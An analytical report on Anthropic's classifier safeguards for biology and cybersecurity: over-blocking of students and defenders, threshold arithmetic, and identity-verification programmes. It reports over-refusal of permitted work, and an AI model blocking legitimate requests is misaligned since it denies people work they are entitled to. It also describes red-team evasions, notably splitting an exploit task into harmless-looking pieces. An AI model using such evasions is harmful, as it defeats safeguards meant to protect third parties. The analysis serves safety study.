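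The 85% drop in fallbacks is an overall figure, and the improvement for any particular person could be larger or smaller. Suppose that at launch Fable 5 blocked 1,000 biology requests, 850 about symptoms, lab results and coursework and 150 from research laboratories. If the new classifier allows the 850 and still blocks the 150, fallbacks drop by 85% but the laboratories notice no difference. These numbers are invented, but the example is consistent with Anthropic's statement that dual-use research remains blocked.

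In September, Fable 5.1 brought a similar change for security. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as telling Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session on average from its cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports this figure alongside 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. The 85% figure is almost certainly the August cut, because Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

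Kelly's post also describes the 60% as a fall in false positives, which isn't quite right, because interventions can include correct blocks and some of the reduction comes from a change in what Anthropic permits. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic regards as more often an attacker's technique because defenders usually have the source. The change helps a company checking its own code, but not a researcher looking for flaws in a home router's software when the maker doesn't publish the source.

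The 60% reduction is relative to Fable 5's "previous safeguards", which may include the classifier that increased flags in July, so the reduction since launch may be smaller. For example, if interventions rose by half in July and then fell by 60%, every 100 at launch would have become 150 in July and 60 in September, a 40% reduction since launch.

The Fable 5.1 system card has better evidence on defensive work than either headline figure. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Because the traffic is real, it avoids the artificiality of exam questions. But the sample includes only sessions that looked purely defensive to the grading model, and a classifier is most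 likely to make mistakes on sessions that don't. Working defenders are probably blocked more often than this sample shows.

Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the classifiers still stop attacks. Anthropic has published much less about whether they do, and it gave no miss rates for biology.

There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every harmful exchange in Anthropic's test set, which is reassuring but also means the set is too easy to reveal a small loss of recall. Anthropic also used an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls, see which ones the system blocked, and try again. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5.

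Outside testers had little success either. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, worked for about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got an exploit by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the dangerous steps. These results make it unlikely that the September change greatly weakened the safeguards. They don't show what share of real attacks gets through, and nobody outside Anthropic could easily measure that.

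In November, Anthropic kept strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on its general model and directed organisations doing beneficial work in those fields to apply for access to Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### What people lose when a request is blocked

The most obvious loss is time, which is also among the least studied. The practitioners quoted above complain of interruptions but don't say how long it took to get round them. Rewording a request may not help much. In the student security competition described earlier, older models refused more often when users explained that they had authorisation, so a defender who spends time writing a justification could make a refusal more likely.

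The loss from weaker answers is easier to measure, and it varies a great deal with the task. One extreme is writing exploits, which penetration testers do legitimately. Anthropic's classifiers fired so consistently on its cybersecurity tests that it considers Fable 5.1 nearly identical on such work to Opus 4.8, the older model that answers blocked requests. A tester who pays for the newer model therefore gets almost none of its advantage. A test on the Firefox browser, in which a model has to turn known crashes into working exploits, shows how large that advantage is. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, while Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, succeeded in 131. Anthropic blocks the work because of this same gap in capability.

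Finding flaws is different. In Anthropic's test on a large collection of open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%. A defender who wants to search source code can do it with Opus 5, which permits this, and on these figures would lose practically nothing. The same goes for repairing flaws, if Compagna's results are typical. Fable 5 produced a secure fix in only 19.0% of the tasks and finished in the middle of the leaderboard, so being sent to another good model might not have hurt much. Some of the anger about blocked defensive work may therefore overstate what the users were missing, at least since Opus 5 became available. (Box, writing at launch, expected the older Opus 4.8 to find real bugs too, only at the previous generation's rate.)

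The outside tester warned that in automated work, a single error could spread from one agent to the session that had started it and halt everything. At the rate the test found for college medicine, a job that sent five such questions to Fable 5 would have had about a 2% chance of getting through all of them, assuming independent errors and no fallback. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that various users had benign requests blocked and that some sessions stopped mid-task, but doesn't say how many sessions or what work they were doing.

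Users may also stop asking about subjects that are often flagged. Constantin describes the over-blocking as a running joke, with one observer complaining that even after the August update Fable 5 wouldn't explain how babies are made. A student who has heard the joke might never try the model for biology, and a security analyst who has seen three fallbacks in a morning might take all security questions to another tool. No published study seems to have looked for this effect with Fable 5. It would be hard to find in a company's own data, because users who avoid a subject produce no flags, so the flag rate falls as it would if the classifier had improved.

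Some users looked for alternatives to Claude. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among different AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla's company benefits when customers use several models, and he gave no numbers. Still, Anthropic made fewer interventions a selling point of the September release, which suggests it thought the complaint was common.

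Switching to another provider is a minor inconvenience for users who can do it. Over-flagging does more harm to those whose employer has approved only one provider, or who have built their software around one.

### The case for a strict launch

Anthropic doesn't deny that the launch safeguards were frustrating, but says the alternative was a delay of weeks or months for everybody. It also says that in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, so the problem wasn't simply neglect.

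The strict launch harmed biologists surprisingly little compared with a delay. If the launch had been delayed, a biologist in June would have used Opus 4.8 for everything. The strict launch let the biologist use Fable 5 to write software or a grant application, though they still got Opus 4.8 for biology.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and the narrower biology classifier on August 7, 59 days later. Export controls kept the model offline for about 19 of those days. If Anthropic had waited for the August classifier, historians, lawyers and most programmers would have lost about 40 days of use. Judging by Anthropic's launch figure, more than 95% of sessions ran without any intervention, so many people benefited from the earlier release.

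This comparison leaves out some losses. A developer whose overnight job halted because of a false flag would have been better off if Fable 5 hadn't existed, since Opus 4.8 would have finished the job. The same is true of anyone who spent a day finding out what the model would and wouldn't answer. Anthropic could have avoided some of these losses without changing the threshold, for instance by making the fallback automatic for API users from the start.

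Anthropic could easily have noticed that exam questions were being blocked, as the outside tester did with a free set of questions. Letting them through is harder, because someone who learned that coursework always got an answer could disguise a dangerous question as homework. A classifier that allows coursework therefore has to be tested against people who pretend to be students, and that takes time. This is a reasonable explanation for some weeks of over-blocking, although a question about giraffes should need little testing.

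It is less clear how much protection the extra strictness added. SC Media reports that in Anthropic's automated tests at launch, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a wide margin from that of better classifiers. Fable 5.1 blocked far less defensive work than Fable 5 and held up about as well against an automated attacker, which suggests that a good part of the launch margin in cybersecurity was making up for accuracy the classifiers didn't yet have. The UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to find a way past the launch safeguards for single requests, though its testers didn't manage to complete a long attack in the time they had.

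Some security executives doubt that strict safeguards achieve much. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency-security firm Ledger, told SecurityBrief that attackers had already had equivalent capabilities for months. If so, the blocks mainly burdened defenders. But the evidence he cited, a wave of recent break-ins, doesn't establish what tools the attackers used. Anthropic's exploit tests also suggest that the underlying model was well ahead of its predecessors.

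That lead will not last, however. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release comparable models with fewer protections within six to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027). After that, strict safeguards on Fable would provide much less protection but would hinder legitimate users who are tied to Claude as much as before.

The argument from delay also works much better for some users than for others. It can justify blocking a student's question in June, because Anthropic meant to stop blocking such questions and largely did within two months. In August the classifier was doing what Anthropic intended, so blocking a virologist's question then needs a different justification. That depends on whether the question is dangerous enough to withhold an answer from everyone who might ask it, and on whether Anthropic can find out who is asking.

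## Using different thresholds for verified users

A penetration tester and an intruder may both paste in the same login page and ask how to get past it. If their conversations are identical, the probe gives them the same score, and no threshold can allow one and block the other. The only difference is the tester's contract, which the developer has to confirm outside the conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore begun to verify the identities of some users and apply looser safeguards to those they approve.

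### What identity adds to a score

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful depend on its score and on how common misuse is in the group it comes from. Verification changes the second of these. Write $s$ for the score of a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and $\pi_g$ for the base rate in group $g$. When misuse is rare, the expected-cost rule is to act if

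$$\frac{s}{1-s} > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}\,\pi_g}$$

Suppose again that a false flag costs $1 and a missed attack $10,000, and that verification makes misuse a hundred times rarer:

| | All users | Verified users |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance of harm at a score of 0.95 | 0.019% | 0.00019% |
| Score above which to act | 0.91 | 0.999 |

The system acts on a request when the chance of harm reaches 0.01%, whether or not the user is verified, but a verified user's request must get a much higher probe score to reach that threshold.

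The table's figures assume that a high score is equally strong evidence in both groups. It is weaker evidence for security professionals, because their legitimate work often scores high. With 90% recall, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 1,800 if the false-positive rate is 0.05%. Google's probe has a false-positive rate of 6.7% on benign security prompts, and at that rate a flag multiplies the odds by only about 13. With a base rate of one in ten million, a flag on a verified professional would then be right about once in 750,000 times.

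On the other hand, a missed attack may do more damage if verified users get a model that writes working exploits. If it does ten times as much damage, the threshold in the table falls from 0.999 to 0.99. The factor of a hundred is also an assumption, and a developer would struggle to measure it because even ten million requests from verified users would include only about one harmful request.

Raising the threshold is also an imprecise way to permit a particular kind of work. If a request to develop an exploit scores 0.97 and a politely worded request for a tool that wipes a company's data scores 0.95, no single threshold allows the first and blocks the second. To do that, a developer needs a separate score for each type of activity, or a second classifier trained on the rules for verified users. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an e-mail to a successful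 applicant, Anthropic writes that it has adjusted the account's safeguards to allow the uses the applicant described. That could mean a higher threshold, different rules or both.

### Why typing "I am authorised" is not enough

The tester could tell the model that the client has agreed to the test. How much weight this claim deserves depends on how often attackers write the same thing. If 10% of legitimate testers and 10% of attackers mention authorisation, the claim doesn't help tell them apart. If 50% of attackers mention it, because they have heard that it works, the claim multiplies the odds that the request comes from an attacker by five.

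Models can misjudge claims of authorisation in either direction. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the model accepts them somewhat too readily. The older models in the student security competition refused honest defenders more often when they mentioned their authorisation.

A checked identity is better evidence than a typed claim because it is harder to fake. A thief would need a stolen passport or a registered company to pass a serious check. Verification therefore makes misuse rarer in the group, but it doesn't establish that each request is authorised. A verified security tester could still attack a company that never hired them.

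### What happens to users who don't verify

Once verified professionals leave the general pool, each remaining security request is more likely to be an attack. Take the earlier example of 20,000 legitimate security requests and ten attacks, and suppose again that misuse is a hundred times rarer among verified users than in the original pool.

| Share of legitimate security requests that come from verified users | Chance that an unverified security request is harmful |
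|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 4.7% |

A student who can't verify is no more dangerous than before and may be asking the same question. But if 90% of the legitimate requests now come from verified users, then as far as the developer can tell, the student's question is ten times as likely to be an attack. Under the expected-cost rule, the developer should then use a stricter threshold. Even so, about 199 of every 200 unverified requests would be legitimate, so failing to verify is weak evidence that any one person is an attacker.

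The effect is strong only if the developer treats security requests separately. Moving 18,000 security requests into a verified group, out of a million requests on all subjects, raises the base rate for everyone else by less than 2%, so a developer with one threshold for all unverified users would have almost no reason to change it.

A developer could also leave the threshold for unverified security requests unchanged, so that verification helps some users without making others worse off. Commercial incentives may work against unverified users, though. Professionals' complaints about over-blocking probably matter most to the developer, and once professionals have their own access, the developer has less reason to improve the classifier for everyone else.

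### Anthropic's programme for security work

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, which replaced a single level in October. Approved users get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with relaxed cybersecurity safeguards.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
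| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

The limits apply to each organisation, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it has admitted. The company reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. While waiting for a decision on a higher level, applicants can use a lower one if they qualify for it.

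An individual applicant needs a paid plan and a physical photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe the security work they do. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs proof in its own name, such as a recent credit for finding a catalogued software flaw, or accreditation from a body like CREST, which assesses testing companies. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

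At every level, Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), extortion and any request with stated malicious intent. Its biology safeguards also remain, so a firm that tests the security of a vaccine laboratory gets no extra help with vaccines. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still encounter some refusals and classifier blocks, even for permitted work.

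### Access for biologists

Anthropic has published less about its Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, approved professionals can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has safeguards designed for research and development. All other safeguards stay on. At the time of the announcement in September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and expected to open enrolment to more scientists soon. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations.

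The successor remains restricted, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* refers to a set of vetted organisations with access through the verification programmes. The announcements do not give the life-sciences programme's approval time or number of participants, or list what an applicant has to prove.

OpenAI publishes more detailed conditions in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form for organisations that want to use its mainline models for biological work. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and requires the research to fit the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine and drug development, public health, genomics and supervised scientific education. The form doesn't specify which safeguards OpenAI relaxes, how long approval takes or how many people an organisation can enrol. OpenAI directs organisations that need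 its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI chooses them partly on their biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, in effect admitting that the ordinary threshold is wrong for them.

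OpenAI runs a cybersecurity programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in it and considers Anthropic's programme similar, though this was before Anthropic introduced its three levels. Approval doesn't remove every interruption in OpenAI's programme either, since approved users may still see a message about a fallback model.

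### Stolen accounts and insiders

A verified account is worth stealing because its safeguards are looser, and a few thefts could undo much of the statistical benefit of verification. Suppose 10,000 verified users send 1,000 requests each in a month, and only one of those ten million requests is harmful. If a thief takes over one account and sends 50 harmful requests before anyone notices, the base rate rises to about five in a million. That is half the rate assumed for ordinary users, up from a hundredth of it before the theft.

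Anthropic tries to prevent this with security requirements. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. It also requires organisations to replace their API keys, the secret codes programs use to log in, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, users will need a form of authentication that a fake login page can't capture, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Red Team Access already requires the stronger authentication, along with company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

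In an earlier account of its safeguards, Anthropic also described paying contractors to watch black markets and public forums for leaked credentials. This could reveal accounts openly for sale, but probably not those a thief keeps for private use.

A user might also rent out verified access deliberately. Customers of the programme need separate approval from Anthropic to serve clients. In the managed services Anthropic approves, the customer's own staff operate the model, and clients see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Someone who secretly lends an account to a friend can ignore these rules, but Anthropic has their name and photo ID, which should discourage some people.

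Insiders are harder to stop because they pass the checks honestly. For the two higher levels, Anthropic requires background checks and limits access to a named team. The caps on team size lower the risk within a single organisation. If one approved user in 10,000 will eventually misuse the model, a team of 75 has about a 0.7% chance of including such a person, compared with 39% for a company with 5,000 approved users. But a thousand teams of 75 would include seven or eight such people on average, so the caps don't stop the overall risk from rising as more teams join.

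OpenAI asks biology customers to regularly review who has access, provide channels for reporting misconduct and name a person responsible for insider threats. Customers must also report any suspected misuse of their access within 24 hours. These precautions are sensible but depend on the customer noticing misuse, so the developer has good reason to keep running the probe on verified accounts and send high-scoring requests to a reviewer, even where the probe no longer blocks them. The reviewer may notice, for example, a virologist who suddenly asks for something far outside the approved project.

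There is little public evidence on how well these measures work. The programme pages give no rates of account theft or misuse among approved users and do not compare false flags before and after approval. The security controls address well-known ways of stealing accounts and should make theft harder, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether verification makes misuse three times rarer or a hundred times rarer.

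### People without an institution

Verification works best for people whose employer is easy to look up. A freelance penetration tester can apply to Anthropic as an individual, but only for Defense Access, which doesn't include penetration testing. Setting up a company may not be enough, because a small firm without any of the standard proofs must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates and show evidence of recent work. A tester who works alone can qualify more easily once their firm has been credited with finding a flaw.

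Defense Access may not be enough for bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to software makers. It lets them check whether a vulnerability is real, but exploit development requires the higher level, and a software maker may want to see a working exploit before paying.

Biology students depend mainly on their universities for access. OpenAI's approved uses include education under an institution's supervision, so a student could benefit if the university enrols, but someone studying independently can't apply. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a different programme, in which a principal investigator at a university or nonprofit can verify once for a discounted subscription and then add the researchers in the lab. The same arrangement could work for looser safeguards, although giving a discount to the wrong person does far less harm than giving them help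 with a pathogen.

Where an organisation is based can also affect whether it is verified. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists several grounds for rejecting an organisation, including the local legal environment, the risk that a government could compel access, and having mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, because even a trustworthy researcher may be unable to resist an order from the state. But the researcher can't do anything about them, and hospitals in that country need protection from hackers as much as hospitals elsewhere. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations abroad.

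### Privacy and the power to decide

Applicants give up some privacy in exchange for fewer blocks. They must provide identity documents, and most participants must also let Anthropic store their data so that it can look for misuse. Staff may review flagged conversations, including any that contain a client's secrets.

Some large customers can avoid having Anthropic retain their data. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the security programme internally under that exemption. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers keep the data in cloud storage they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects a client's secrets better, but an organisation that reviews its own flags may be slower to notice or report misconduct by its staff. Individual researchers have no comparable option.

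*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a critical blog post, compares Anthropic's security programme to banks' "know your customer" checks. Banks learn what is normal for each customer and look harder at the risky ones. The author can't tell whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from lawsuits. Unlike banks, which follow rules written by governments, AI companies have mostly written their own.

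Those rules give the companies wide discretion. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI may suspend a biology customer without a refund if it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. A rejected applicant to Anthropic's security programme can reapply after seven days, but the programme page mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company.

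Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of these decisions. It sells Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and now runs on Mythos 5.2. A company that wants to sell a competing scanner built on the verified models needs Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that customers can prompt directly. That restriction has a plausible safety reason, since anyone might be typing the prompts, and nothing in the rules shows that Anthropic favours its own product. But a rejected competitor would have difficulty knowing whether Anthropic had decided on safety or commercial grounds.

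Publishing approval rates by country and type of applicant would make unfair patterns easier to find. Outside bodies could also take over some of the decisions about who counts as a legitimate professional. Anthropic already accepts CREST accreditation or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, as proof from testing firms that apply for Red Team Access. But Anthropic still makes the final decision, and students have no equivalent proof.
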